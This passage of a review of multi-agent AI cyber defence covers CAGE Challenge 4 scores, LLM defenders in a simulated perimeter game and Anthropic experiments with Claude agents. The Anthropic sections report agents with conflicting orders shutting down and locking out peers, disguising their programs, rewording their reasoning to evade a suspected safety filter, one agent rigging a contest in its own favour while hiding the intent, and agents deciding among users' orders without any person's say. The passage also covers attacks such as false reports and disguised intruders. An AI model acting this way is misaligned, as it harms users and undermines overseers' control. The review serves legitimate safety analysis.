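Some of the damage affected only the score. In another version, the supervisor issued orders without pausing, about 400 per episode, of which 74 took effect. This version scored 327 points worse than one in which the supervisor waited for agents to be free, even though the agents in both versions carried out exactly the same actions in all 100 episodes.

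### Agents that exchange messages

KEEP's competition entry did not use the 8-bit messages. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) assigned meanings to the bits and used language models as agents. Five bits show which agents' areas an attack seems to come from, two show how badly the sender's area is compromised, and the last shows whether the sender is busy. They tested a team of five LLM agents, a team of five reinforcement learning agents based on KEEP, and a mixed team with an LLM at headquarters and four reinforcement learning agents elsewhere.

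The reinforcement learning team scored an average of −493 across several types of attacker, and the LLM team scored −2,547. Each test consisted of only two episodes, but the gap is far larger than the spread in either team's scores. Against an attacker that concentrated on disruption, the LLM team did worse than no defence.

That comparison put the language models at a disadvantage. The KEEP agents had trained on this scoring system, while the LLM agents were given no description of it. The LLM agents were also told that restoring machines disrupts users, so they avoided restoring them. Their team ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is now several generations old. It took about 104 times as long as the other team, but that is still only a second or two per decision, which might be fast enough on a live network.

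Castro and colleagues looked more closely at the mixed team with its best model, o3-mini. The LLM agent mostly analysed machines and set up decoys, but when a teammate's message reported a possible compromise, it sometimes removed processes as a precaution or blocked traffic. It also misread messages, for instance by attributing agent 3's warning to agent 4. An agent that blocks traffic because of such a mistake could cut off users in a healthy zone and leave the infected one connected. Castro and colleagues do not count how often misreadings led to harmful actions.

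Castro and colleagues conclude that the agents communicated effectively, but the evidence is thin because they did not run the same team without messages. Their design also included the busy signal that Rice and colleagues' supervisor lacked, but the LLM agent made poor use of its own. To keep this agent active, they had omitted the option to wait from its instructions. In one episode, about a fifth of its 499 explanations said that a decoy was still being set up and that it would analyse the machine in the meantime. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards any such order while the agent is busy.

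Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, let agents learn for themselves what their messages should mean. They used smaller networks than the one in CAGE Challenge 4, with one agent in each subnet. Their method, DIAL, has agents exchange ordinary numbers during training, and feedback from the receiver adjusts what the sender transmits. After training, DIAL rounds each number to a single bit. The comparison team used QMIX and sent no messages. In the results below, monitoring detected only half of the attacker's actions.

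| Network | DIAL, one-bit messages | QMIX, no messages |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −3.6 | −7.8 |
| Small, with an ordinary user | −18.4 | −32.7 |
| Large | −26.4 | −43.4 |

One-bit messages seem to help, and Contractor and colleagues found that more bits did not help further. But some of DIAL's advantage may come from the extra permission to investigate that messages gave its agents. Agents could analyse a machine only after a local alert or a message from a teammate. The QMIX agents presumably had to wait for an alert of their own, and monitoring missed half of the attacker's actions. In simpler tests without this extra permission, DIAL scored slightly worse than QMIX.

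The second row also shows that adding an ordinary user to the small network made DIAL's penalties five times as large and QMIX's four times. Contractor and colleagues attribute this increase to the handling of false alarms, because the scoring deducts points for needless investigations, removals and blocks. Messages reduced the increase, but most of it remained.

None of these experiments tested the effect of false messages. A teammate that responds to a warning by inspecting its own machines gathers new evidence, but if it blocks traffic at once, a false warning spreads the sender's mistake, much as the Patriot batteries' reports did.

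### From the score to a live network

CAGE Challenge 4 tests defenders against a single scripted attacker, and their scores depend heavily on how that attacker behaves. Rice and colleagues wrote another attacker with the same available actions, but it gained administrator rights faster and kept returning to machines it already controlled. Against this attacker, KEEP's loss grew from 187 to 1,116 points and H-MARL's from 136 to 843.

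A defender that has learned to expect a particular attacker can perform badly even against a weaker one. King and colleagues slowed the attackers in CAGE 2 by making them skip about half their turns. A leading entry, which classified the attacker and then applied a policy for that type, misclassified the slowed attackers and scored up to 1,982 per cent worse. That entry was a single defender. In a team, a defender that applies the wrong policy also changes the conditions for the other agents, which have learned to work with teammates that behave as they did in training.

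The simulated attackers do not deliberately provoke false alarms either. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) addresses attackers that use a network's own legitimate tools and tamper with monitoring data so that automated defences overreact. Under the competition's rules, an attacker could try to provoke an overreaction with a noisy scan, which takes one step and has a 75 per cent chance of raising an alert. If the defender responds by restoring the machine, the defender is busy for five steps, long enough for an intruder to exploit another machine nearby.

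A published score is also for a single trained team, and the same training method can produce a much better or worse one. Rice and colleagues repaired faults in KEEP's training program, then trained it three times from different random starting points. The resulting teams scored −317, −219 and −190. That spread is wider than the gap between KEEP and the competition's winner, so an organisation that retrained its defenders after its network changed could not assume the new team would be as good as the old one.

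The scoring reflects only some of what a network's owner cares about. Castro and colleagues note that it mostly penalises loss of service, although many real intruders compromise a network without interrupting service. Restoring a machine is also unrealistically reliable in the simulation. It always returns the machine to a clean state after five steps, whereas the stored copy in the web shop contained the same suspicious program. *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense* (2025), which compares several learning methods on CAGE Challenge 4, also reports gaps between what the agents learn and practical defence.

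King and colleagues acknowledge that turning an agent's simple actions into real security measures needs further engineering, and that the effect of such agents on the network's users is still unknown. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. The simulation also has no administrators installing updates and no second security product following separate instructions, so even a perfect score would not show whether a team could share a network with defenders it had never trained with.

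## Language-model defenders guarding a perimeter: three ways to divide the work

Unlike the blue agents in CAGE Challenge 4, many defenders have no zones of their own. Several can reach the same attacker, and unless they decide who goes, all of them may go while a second attacker gets through. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) compared three ways for LLM agents to decide, using a simulated game in which four defenders guard a region against intruders.

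### The game, the teams and the radio

The arena is a square 100 units on each side. Two or four intruders start about 90 units from the region and win if one of them enters it within 40 seconds, which counts as a breach. A defender stops an intruder by colliding with it. The collision destroys the intruder and disables the defender for the rest of the episode, so four defenders can stop at most four intruders. Each defender sees only a 60-degree wedge reaching 35 units ahead, so it must search for intruders as well as chase them.

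Every second, each defender needs a task. It can pursue a known intruder, hold one of four stations around the region, or scout one of 16 cells of the arena. Conventional control software then steers the defender ten times a second. The intruders also run on LLMs. Except where noted, all agents used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model.

In the commander team, one defender's LLM assigns everyone a task by radio. If that defender is lost, the lowest-numbered survivor takes over. In the auction team, each defender scores every task it could take, its LLM adjusts the scores, and a consensus auction assigns the tasks. The independent team uses the same LLMs and scoring but has no auction, so each defender takes the task it scores highest.

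Each team played under five network conditions:

- an ideal network, where every message arrives a tenth of a second after it leaves;
- independent loss, where each exchange between two defenders has a 30 per cent chance of failing;
- burst loss, with the same average rate but failures that come in runs;
- short radio range, where only defenders within 15 units of each other have a direct link and the others depend on relays;
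- false reports, where one compromised defender reports an intruder 10 units away from its true position.

With three teams, two numbers of intruders, five conditions and 30 random starting positions, that made 900 episodes.

### How a consensus auction settles who goes

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, designed the auction for fleets of autonomous vehicles. It has no auctioneer. Each vehicle keeps a table of the highest bid it knows of for each task and who made it, and the vehicles exchange tables until the tables match.

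A bid in the perimeter game is the value of a task minus deductions for travel, leaving a useful station, switching tasks and the risk of losing the defender. Pursuing any known intruder is worth 1.2 points. At normal priority, it is worth up to one point more if the intruder could soon reach the region and the defender can catch it in time. In one recorded case, pursuing intruder 0 was worth 2.06 points to defender 0. Subtracting 0.28 for travel, 0.17 for leaving its station, 0.13 for risk and 0.05 for switching tasks left a bid of 1.43.

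The LLM affects this number only indirectly. It picks one of four preset sets of weights, rates each intruder as a low, medium or high priority, and may mark up to three tasks as preferred, which adds 0.2 to each. It can make pursuing an intruder less attractive, but it cannot remove the pursuit from the list.

In the example below, defender 0's bids come from that recorded case, and defender 3's are invented.

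| Task | Defender 0 bids | Defender 3 bids |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue intruder 0 | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Pursue intruder 1 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Hold own station | 0.38 | 0.30 |

1. Each defender enters its highest bid in its own table. Both choose intruder 0.
2. They exchange tables, and each keeps the higher bid for every task. Defender 0 finds that 1.60 beats its 1.43 and records defender 3 as the winner of intruder 0.
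3. Defender 0 looks for its best remaining task. Nobody has bid for intruder 1, so it enters 1.42 there and sends out the change.
4. Defender 3 copies the new entry, which does not affect its own task. Once a defender's table has stayed the same for three rounds, it adopts the result. Until then it carries on with its previous task.

A round takes a tenth of a second, and the auction restarts every second. Without the auction, both defenders would chase intruder 0, each with good reason, and neither would chase intruder 1. The defenders avoid this simple form of miscoordination by exchanging one number.

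The resulting assignment has no conflicts, but it is not always the best one. Suppose defender 0 is badly placed for intruder 1 and bids only 0.90 for it. Defender 3 still wins intruder 0, and the two winning bids total 2.50. Swapping the two defenders' targets would have raised the total to 2.93, but defender 3 has no reason to give up its first choice.

In the auction, a defender can also mistake silence for agreement. If defender 0 receives nothing from defender 3 for three rounds, its table looks settled and it sets off after intruder 0. If messages are lost independently, a direct link fails three times in a row with probability 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. The burst settings that Ullah and colleagues chose raise this to about 12 per cent for the same average loss. However, the other two defenders pass on what they hear, so a silent link seldom matters while the team is within range.

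### Breaches, doubled pursuits and missed scouting

Intruders breached the region in 15 per cent of the auction team's episodes, 32 per cent of the commander team's and 29 per cent of the independent team's, excluding episodes with false reports. The commander team's rate was 17 percentage points higher than the auction team's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true differences plausible given the data) of 9 to 24 points. The independent team's rate was 14 points higher than the auction team's, with an interval of 6 to 22. The data show no clear difference between the commander and independent teams.

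Nearly all of the difference came from episodes with four intruders, where the breach rates were 23 per cent for the auction team, 53 per cent for the commander team and 54 per cent for the independent team. With two intruders, the independent team had the fewest breaches, 4 in 120 episodes against 8 for the auction team, though that difference could easily be chance. Four defenders can send two after each of two intruders, but when there are four intruders, sending two defenders after the same one leaves another unopposed.

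The 40-second limit hides some failures. Half of the four-intruder episodes without a breach ended with an intruder still flying, and most of those intruders were still closing in. But even if every such episode had ended in a breach, the auction team's breach rate with four intruders would have risen to only 50 per cent, against 74 for the commander team and 86 for the independent team.

Ullah and colleagues also checked once a second whether two or more defenders had the same task. On the ideal network, they found this in none of the 2,035 checks of the auction team and in 68 per cent of checks of the independent team. This duplication left more intruders unchased. Intruders that a defender had spotted had no pursuer 42 per cent of the time against the independent team and 13 per cent of the time against the auction team.

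The commander team failed in a different way, by almost never scouting. Only 16 of the 39,077 tasks its LLM assigned were scouting. Defenders stayed at their stations until an intruder came into view, and intruders went unseen for 59 per cent of their time in play, compared with 41 per cent against the auction team. The commander team hardly ever doubled up, and it left known intruders without a pursuer for 14 per cent of the time, about as little as the auction team.

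### Lost messages, short range and false reports

A commander has to receive reports and send orders, so a bad network should affect it most. The breach counts below, each out of 60 episodes, are mostly consistent with this.

| Network | Commander team | Auction team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 15 | 9 | 14 |
| Independent loss | 14 | 10 | 15 |
| Burst loss | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Short radio range | 26 | 8 | 21 |
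| False reports | 22 | 12 | 16 |

The clearest evidence comes from short communication range, which raised the commander team's breach rate by 18 percentage points (interval 1 to 36). Only 61 per cent of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. In one episode, the commander repeatedly ordered the pursuit of an intruder, but the orders never reached a defender who could carry them out, and the intruder got in. In the auction team, a defender that is cut off carries on with its own bids.

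The auction team's result under short range is also the strangest in the study. Its surviving defenders were all in contact with one another only 14 per cent of the time, and doubled tasks returned, appearing in 27 per cent of checks, yet breaches did not rise. This may be because defenders who could not hear which ground their teammates had covered scouted more than twice as much before the first sighting. The team may also have been somewhat lucky, since the interval includes a true rise of up to 10 points.

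Other work is less favourable to auctions on bad networks. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, tested six allocation methods without LLMs, most of them with four robots and ten places to visit. One method, related to the consensus auction, has robots bid for several tasks ahead. It became unreliable as communication worsened, and earlier studies of it had found both duplicated tasks and tasks that nobody took. Two other methods reached stable allocations in every condition tested. In one, each robot works out the whole team's assignment for itself. In the other, each robot plans for itself and some teammates, then uses messages to correct wrong guesses.

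With false reports, the commander team's breach rate rose by 12 points and the auction team's by 5. This is weak evidence that false reports caused more breaches or hurt one team more than the other, because the intervals for both rises and for the difference between them include zero. The auction did not filter out false reports. Defenders accept whichever report of an intruder has the latest observation time, and in 50 of the auction team's 60 episodes at least one defender accepted a false one. The auction decides who should chase an intruder but cannot check where the intruder is. The harm was probably modest because the error in the reported position was small compared with a sensor's 35-unit range, so a defender heading for the false position would often have seen the real intruder on the way.

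### More authority for a weak model

In a second version of the auction team, the LLMs had more control over their bids. Each could set all 12 weights in the formula, within limits, and multiply the value of pursuing each intruder by a number from 0 to 2. Choosing 0 in effect meant ignoring that intruder.

With the cheap model, breaches rose from 15 to 53 per cent, an increase of 38 points (interval 30 to 45). Once an intruder was known, the model typically raised the value of pursuit and cut the values of watching the approaches and scouting. In one recorded answer, it wrote that it was "shifting focus from defense to interception" because two intruders were closing in. This is sensible for one defender, but when all four do it, none of them is looking for the third and fourth intruders. Intruders did go unseen for more of the time.

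GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, did not make this mistake. It put more weight on watching and scouting before contact, then shifted towards pursuit afterwards. On the ideal network with four intruders, it let intruders through in 7 of 30 episodes, compared with 23 of 30 for the cheap model with the same freedom to set the weights. But the cheap model also let intruders through in only 7 of 30 episodes when it was limited to choosing among ready-made options. In this game, letting the stronger model set the weights had no measurable advantage over limiting the cheap model in this way, and the stronger model's list price per token was 13 to 16 times as high.

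### Intruders disguised as birds

Ullah and colleagues then added a bird and two civilian drones to the airspace, and gave the defenders' LLMs a picture of every object they had detected. A defender that hits a bird is out of action, as it would be after hitting an intruder. In a further test, the pictures of the intruders showed drones built from stuffed birds. The disguise was poor because two of the four drones were pictured in somebody's hand and another on an office desk.

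Without the disguise, GPT-6.1 Sol destroyed all 20 intruders in five episodes as an auction team with full control over its weights. With the disguise, it destroyed 4, because it assigned no value to pursuing an intruder in 59 per cent of its answers, up from 1 per cent. As commander, it destroyed 14 of 20 intruders without the disguise and 2 with it.

This is a correlated error, like that of the Patriot batteries, because all four defenders ran the same model and received the same picture of each intruder. An auction cannot correct it, because an auction assigns no defender to an intruder that they all value at zero. Mixing models might have helped less than expected, since the cheap model, from a different developer, also mistook many of the disguised intruders for birds.

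The LLMs had independent evidence that could have corrected the mistake. They had each object's velocity, and the intruders often flew faster than any bird or civilian drone in the game could. Most teams dismissed fast intruders less often than slow ones, but the share of fast intruders dismissed or downgraded still ranged from 10 to 56 per cent across teams.

A one-sentence warning that some intruders might be disguised as birds largely restored GPT-6.1 Sol's performance, and it then destroyed 14 of 20 intruders in either role. The warning did not help the cheap model's auction team, which still rated more than half of the intruders as low priority and lost 11 of its 20 defenders to birds and civilian drones, up from 5 without the warning. Five episodes per team are too few to estimate rates precisely. The warning also described the exact trick, which a real defender would seldom know in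 advance.

### Was it the auction that helped?

Ullah and colleagues conclude that the best team used a dedicated protocol outside the LLMs to resolve their conflicts. The comparison with the independent team supports this well, because the two teams had the same model, formula and starting positions, and differed only in the auction and the prompt sentences describing it. With the auction, duplicated tasks almost disappeared, and breaches with four intruders fell by more than half.

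The independent team was easy to beat, however. The formula gives such a high value to pursuing a known intruder that nearly every defender that knows of one will favour chasing it, which works only if something then sends the surplus defenders elsewhere. Ullah and colleagues say that this team isolates the effect of the auction and is not the best that independent agents could do. Because each defender knew its teammates' exact positions, a rule such as "leave an intruder to whoever is nearest" would have avoided many duplicate pursuits without any messages, provided the defenders knew of the same intruders.

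The comparison with the commander team does not support the conclusion, because the commander had hardly any conflicts to resolve. Its problem was that it did not scout. The auction team scouted because the hand-written formula gives scouting a value, and the commander had no such formula. Central control may not have caused the lack of scouting. In a check before the main study, the same cheap model, given an earlier version of the prompt, assigned a scout in 59 of 60 answers where one was needed. Something in the later prompt or in live play made it passive.

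A stronger commander also closes most of the gap. With GPT-6.1 Sol in command, intruders breached the region in 8 of 30 episodes on the ideal network with four intruders, one more than against the auction team. Under false reports, it allowed 4 breaches in 60 episodes, fewer than any other team. Nobody has tested it with lost messages or short range, where a better model can do little if its orders don't arrive.

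The team using the cheap model with more authority is the strongest counterexample. It ran the full auction, yet intruders breached the region 24 percentage points more often than they did against the independent team, which had no auction. Dividing tasks without conflict helps little if the agents bid low on the tasks worth doing.

The 900 episodes therefore fit a broader explanation at least as well, which is that fixed rules around a weak model produced the good result. The auction was one of those rules. The formula was another, and it set the value of scouting and stopped the model from ignoring an intruder. Ullah and colleagues could have tested this explanation by running the auction team with the formula's standard weights and no LLM, but they report no such run. In situations they constructed while designing the formula, the standard weights alone gave every known intruder a pursuer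 and sent spare defenders to scout. The LLMs' choices may have improved on that, made no difference, or been slightly worse. The leading entries in CAGE Challenge 4 also relied on hand-written rules.

### What the simulation leaves out

The game pauses while the models generate their responses. A commander's call took a median of 2.0 seconds with the cheap model and 5.7 seconds with GPT-6.1 Sol. An intruder at full speed covers about 6 units in 2.0 seconds and 16 in 5.7, and its whole approach takes little more than half a minute. If the game kept running, the stronger model's orders would be based on positions out of date by about a sixth of the approach, and its advantage as commander might disappear. An auction team could cope better, because its defenders can bid with the standard weights until their LLMs respond, while a commander team has only its old orders. Lott and Honary measured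 typical computing times from 5 milliseconds to 1.3 seconds for methods without an LLM, so speed is another reason to make the missing comparison.

The physics is also simple. Defenders are points moving in two dimensions, with no wind, and their sensors never miss or misjudge an intruder within view. More importantly, every defender always knows exactly where its teammates are, even without radio contact. This probably inflates the results of all three teams when radio range is short. Security agents, like the two that fought over server 7, may know far less about each other.

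The team of four defenders was also very small. A larger team would need more messages to agree, but it would lose less when two defenders pursued the same intruder. The advantage of an auction might therefore grow or shrink with team size, and the study's results do not show which.

The experiment also tested only a mild attack, in which the compromised defender lied about one position but bid honestly. An attacker who controlled a bidder could offer 10 points for the most dangerous intruder, win it every second and stay at home, while the auction sent the other defenders elsewhere. In the commander team, the compromised defender was never the commander. Dishonest bidding and a compromised commander both seem worse than the attack in the experiment.

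### Earlier teams that talked to each other

Earlier research, by contrast, seemed to favour central control. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) tested LLMs as planners for teams of 4 to 32 simulated robots that moved and lifted boxes. In one design, each robot had its own LLM, and the LLMs talked in turn until they agreed on a plan. In another, a single LLM planned for every robot. In the best design, a central LLM proposed a plan, each robot's LLM checked its own part, and the central LLM revised the plan until none of the robots' LLMs objected.

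| Task | Dialogue only | Central planner | Central plan with local checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving boxes | 25% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Moving boxes that can collide | 0% | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| Warehouse | 0% | 15% | 62.5% |
| Lifting boxes | 52.5% | 90% | 100% |

The figures show the share of trials in which the team finished its task. Dialogue did worst in all four. The agents repeated what others had said or stuck to their own proposals, and the conversation continued until it ran out of rounds or exceeded the length of text the model could handle. Some of that would improve with current models, since the agents ran on the 2023 version of GPT-4. The robots also had full knowledge of their surroundings and no opponent, which suits a central planner.

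The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the agents in the auction team exchange numbers instead of conversing, and a rule forces the exchange to end. Bids also rule out the kind of misreading seen in CAGE Challenge 4, where an LLM agent attributed one teammate's warning to another. Ullah and colleagues cite a study of 260 agent configurations, which likewise found that whether coordination helps depends on the task.

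The central planner in Chen and colleagues' tests did well with few robots and much worse with many. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), a survey, finds the same pattern across the field and reports that fully decentralised teams communicate heavily and often perform poorly. Ullah and colleagues did not try the design that performed best in 2023. With it, a defender in the perimeter game could have used its own LLM to alert a passive commander that nobody was watching the southern approach, but only while its radio worked.

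## Claude agents with incompatible orders on one system

The four defenders in the perimeter game had the same goal and only had to agree on who would do what. Agents with incompatible orders are harder to reconcile. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, that show what such agents do to each other. The agents were rewriting software, playing games and looking for flaws in code rather than guarding a system. But some of them could stop each other's programs and lock each other's accounts, and a security agent needs the same powers for its ordinary work.

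### Three copies, three languages, one program

In the central experiment, three copies of one Claude model each ran on a separate virtual machine. A fourth machine held a Python program. One copy had orders to convert the program to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript, so at most one of them could succeed. Nobody told the agents about each other. They had administrator rights and four hours. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

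All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they responded with sabotage. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own programs as something harmless or as another agent's work. Anthropic says this happened consistently, but doesn't report how many runs included sabotage.

An agent could decide to use force through fairly reasonable thinking. In one recorded passage, a copy of Mythos Preview considered cutting off the others' access, which it called "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless fight that would make the live system unusable. A defensive agent ordered to keep a system running would find the same argument persuasive.

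A run could end by force (one agent locked the others out), by passivity (all but one gave up) or in a truce that every agent accepted, or it could remain unresolved. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. The only exact share Anthropic states is for Mythos 5, with which 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce.

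That figure includes runs in which one agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace, so it shows how the conflict ended but not how much damage came first. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can resort to force sooner. Even if defending agents resolve a fight within two hours, an intruder could use that time while they are busy with each other.

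### What the truces left undone

In many of the runs that ended well, the agents left notes in the shared files explaining that their orders conflicted and apologising. They also removed their hostile programs and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not. Asking a person was the right response because none of the agents had the authority to rank the three orders.

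In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict themselves by holding a contest over which language performed best. The Rust agent's recorded reasoning shows that it expected Rust to win on the measures it was proposing, and that it took care not to look as if it had picked them for that reason. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up the conversions their users had ordered. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the agents' agreement left out the requirements of two of the three users.

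A lockout would also have left one user satisfied and two unsatisfied. The contest did less damage, but in both cases the agents decided whose order would count. Something similar could happen with server 7. If the security agent and the availability agent agreed that keeping the shop open mattered more, they would stop isolating and restoring the server, and the monitoring screens would look normal. The suspect server would then stay online even though no one at the company had decided that it should.

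### An accidental fight over a shared folder

Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but did not identify the case. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on testing Mythos 5 before release, describes an unplanned case. Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems, and a faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call a service. Many of them shut down the agents they were sharing with, and tried to protect themselves with disguised names and decoys. Some thought a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for certain words and shutting them down, so they changed their vocabulary.

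These agents interfered with each other although nobody had given them incompatible orders. The cause was probably miscoordination, since agents that knew about each other could have taken turns or moved to separate folders. Like the availability agent with server 7, they could tell that something had stopped but not why.

Anthropic found only one such case in its monitoring of internal use, and classes the behaviour as rarer than other problems that appeared in under 0.01 per cent of the outputs it checked. This is reassuring about Claude agents in general but less informative about agents that share a workspace, because most of the monitored agents presumably did not share one.

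### Copies of one model make the same choice

Agents that share a model and similar instructions often make similar choices, even when they have a huge range of options. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name. In another group, where each agent had to create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other. The agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

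Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others, but all do better if nobody betrays than if everybody does. The agents could exchange messages, but they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

Unlike choosing the same name, choosing the same way to use a limited resource can do harm. In a further experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They soon set up programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

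The overload resembles the congestive collapse at AWS, where a program kept retrying work that had already timed out. Engineers had written that program's retry rule and could have examined it in advance, but the Claude agents devised theirs as they worked, so a review of their instructions would not have revealed it.

Similar choices also make large failures more likely without changing the average loss. Suppose ten defenders each guard one server, and after a software update each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly isolating its own. The service fails if it loses four or more servers. If the defenders err independently, the chance of failure is about 0.1 per cent. If they all make the same choice, they isolate either every server or none, and the chance of failure is 5 per cent, about fifty times as high. The expected loss is half a server in both cases, and a test of one defender would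 give the same error rate for both teams.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. This may be true across an industry, but within one company, ten copies of the same security product could have nearly identical instructions and receive the same alert in the same second.

### Trusting a liar, overruling a witness

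Agents in a team also have to decide how much to trust each other. Anthropic tested this with a listener that relied on reports from four scripted scouts to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of several routes to take. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that any scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

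Newer models were better at noticing lies. As the dishonest scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

In another experiment, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and each deciding fact was known to only one agent, so the group had to believe what a single member reported in order to choose correctly. Over 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models between 17 and 36 per cent. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

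Most groups did worse than chance, which would have given 50 per cent. They had enough information between them, but followed the evidence they all had. Anthropic compares this with research on human groups, whose members often don't mention facts that only they know, or stop pressing them once the others agree.

A security team could fail in the same way. Suppose four defenders see a burst of unusual traffic, and one of them also has a record showing that it comes from a scheduled update. If the other three read the traffic as an attack and the team decides by majority vote, it will cut off the update server. The three matching votes are false corroboration, as the matching Patriot reports were, but here one defender has the record that would correct the mistake.

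Anthropic points out that making agents more or less trusting in general would not solve both problems. A more sceptical agent would resist the lying scout but also dismiss the lone defender with the update record. A better remedy in this example is for the other three to read the record themselves, so they can check the fact without first deciding whom to trust.

### A coordinated search for software flaws

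The agents coordinated more successfully when they did not depend on each other's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent ruled on whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, the researchers assigned independent agents parts of the projects' core code to search. The results below are for Mythos Preview, with effort measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces.

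| | Coordinated group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core code only | about 5 | 3.2 |

The group found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but it used four times as many tokens, and about half of its findings were outside the core code, which the independent agents could not leave. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within the core code, so much of the group's advantage may have come from its freedom to search where flaws were easy to find. Still, the group's agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that such groups will eventually outperform independent agents. Testing this would require letting independent agents search the same code with the same number of tokens.

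Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. If those 21 were typical, the group missed about 40 per cent of the flaws in the core code. Agents that choose their own targets, and tend to make similar choices, may overlook the same places, so a security team has reason to assign some areas as well.

Coordination was much harder in a project whose parts had to fit together. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy browser game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few were accepted, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Defensive agents can't rely on working separately,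 as the web shop example showed.

Telling the game-builders to obey one agent as chief executive made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that this was because the chief executive had no power to cancel work or control budgets. On this view, the experiment provides little evidence about a central leader with real authority, who could have prevented the fight over the three languages by choosing one before work began.

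More coordination is not always better. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes incidents in which agents meant to work independently coordinated without permission.

### Would security agents fight each other?

These experiments could matter to defenders because security agents from different vendors may share a system, have different orders, interpret each other's changes as an attack and retaliate, though any of these steps might not happen.

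Agents are likely to share a system wherever a company buys several security products, and Claude models already do defensive work. Anthropic, for example, made Mythos 5 available to vetted partners that defend critical software. Agents also need broad permissions to fight each other. The researchers gave every agent administrator rights, which a careful company might not do, but a defender that can't stop a program or lock an account can't do much about an intruder either. The assumption that agents have such rights is therefore most plausible for the most autonomous defenders, and few of those seem to be in use so far.

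The researchers designed the experiment's orders to be completely incompatible. Defenders' orders are more likely to clash over particular machines at particular times, so their fights might be smaller and less frequent. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that the experiment shows how a conflict develops once it exists, and that its percentages cannot be used to estimate how often conflicts occur in practice. But the agents with the mathematics problems fought even though their orders did not clash, so defenders might need less provocation than the experiment supplied.

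The step from unexplained changes to suspicion is the best supported. Every model tested assumed hostile intent, even though its task was only to convert a program. A security agent is told to look for intruders, and locked accounts and disguised programs are common signs of them. If one defender hides its program from another, the second has good reason to treat the program as an attack.

Telling the defenders about each other might prevent much of this. The experiment compared different models, not different instructions, so it does not show how much a sentence naming the other two agents would have helped. In a separate pricing game, three to eight Claude agents used a public price list to match each other's prices to the penny without exchanging messages. Agents can evidently coordinate when they can see what the others are doing, but they have much less information when a server has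 gone silent.

The findings are hardest to extend from copies of one Claude model to a mixture of products. A truce depended on one agent leaving a note and the others finding, understanding and believing it. That is probably easier for copies of the same model, which may look for notes in the same places they would leave them. Another vendor's model may be quicker or slower to reach a truce, and a simple health checker can't read a note. The Claude models have also changed since the study. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer ones in November.

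Unlike the agents converting software, defenders also have a reason to refuse a truce, because the offer may come from an intruder. An intruder can write an apology, claim to be another security product with conflicting orders, and ask the defender to stand down. Being ready to believe such notes helped Mythos 5 agents end their fights, but a defender that believed an intruder's note would let the intruder in. A defender can safely accept a truce only if something outside the agents, such as rules enforced between them, confirms who is offering it.

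## Plans for large teams of cyber defenders: NATO's reference architecture and the UK's Cyber Shield

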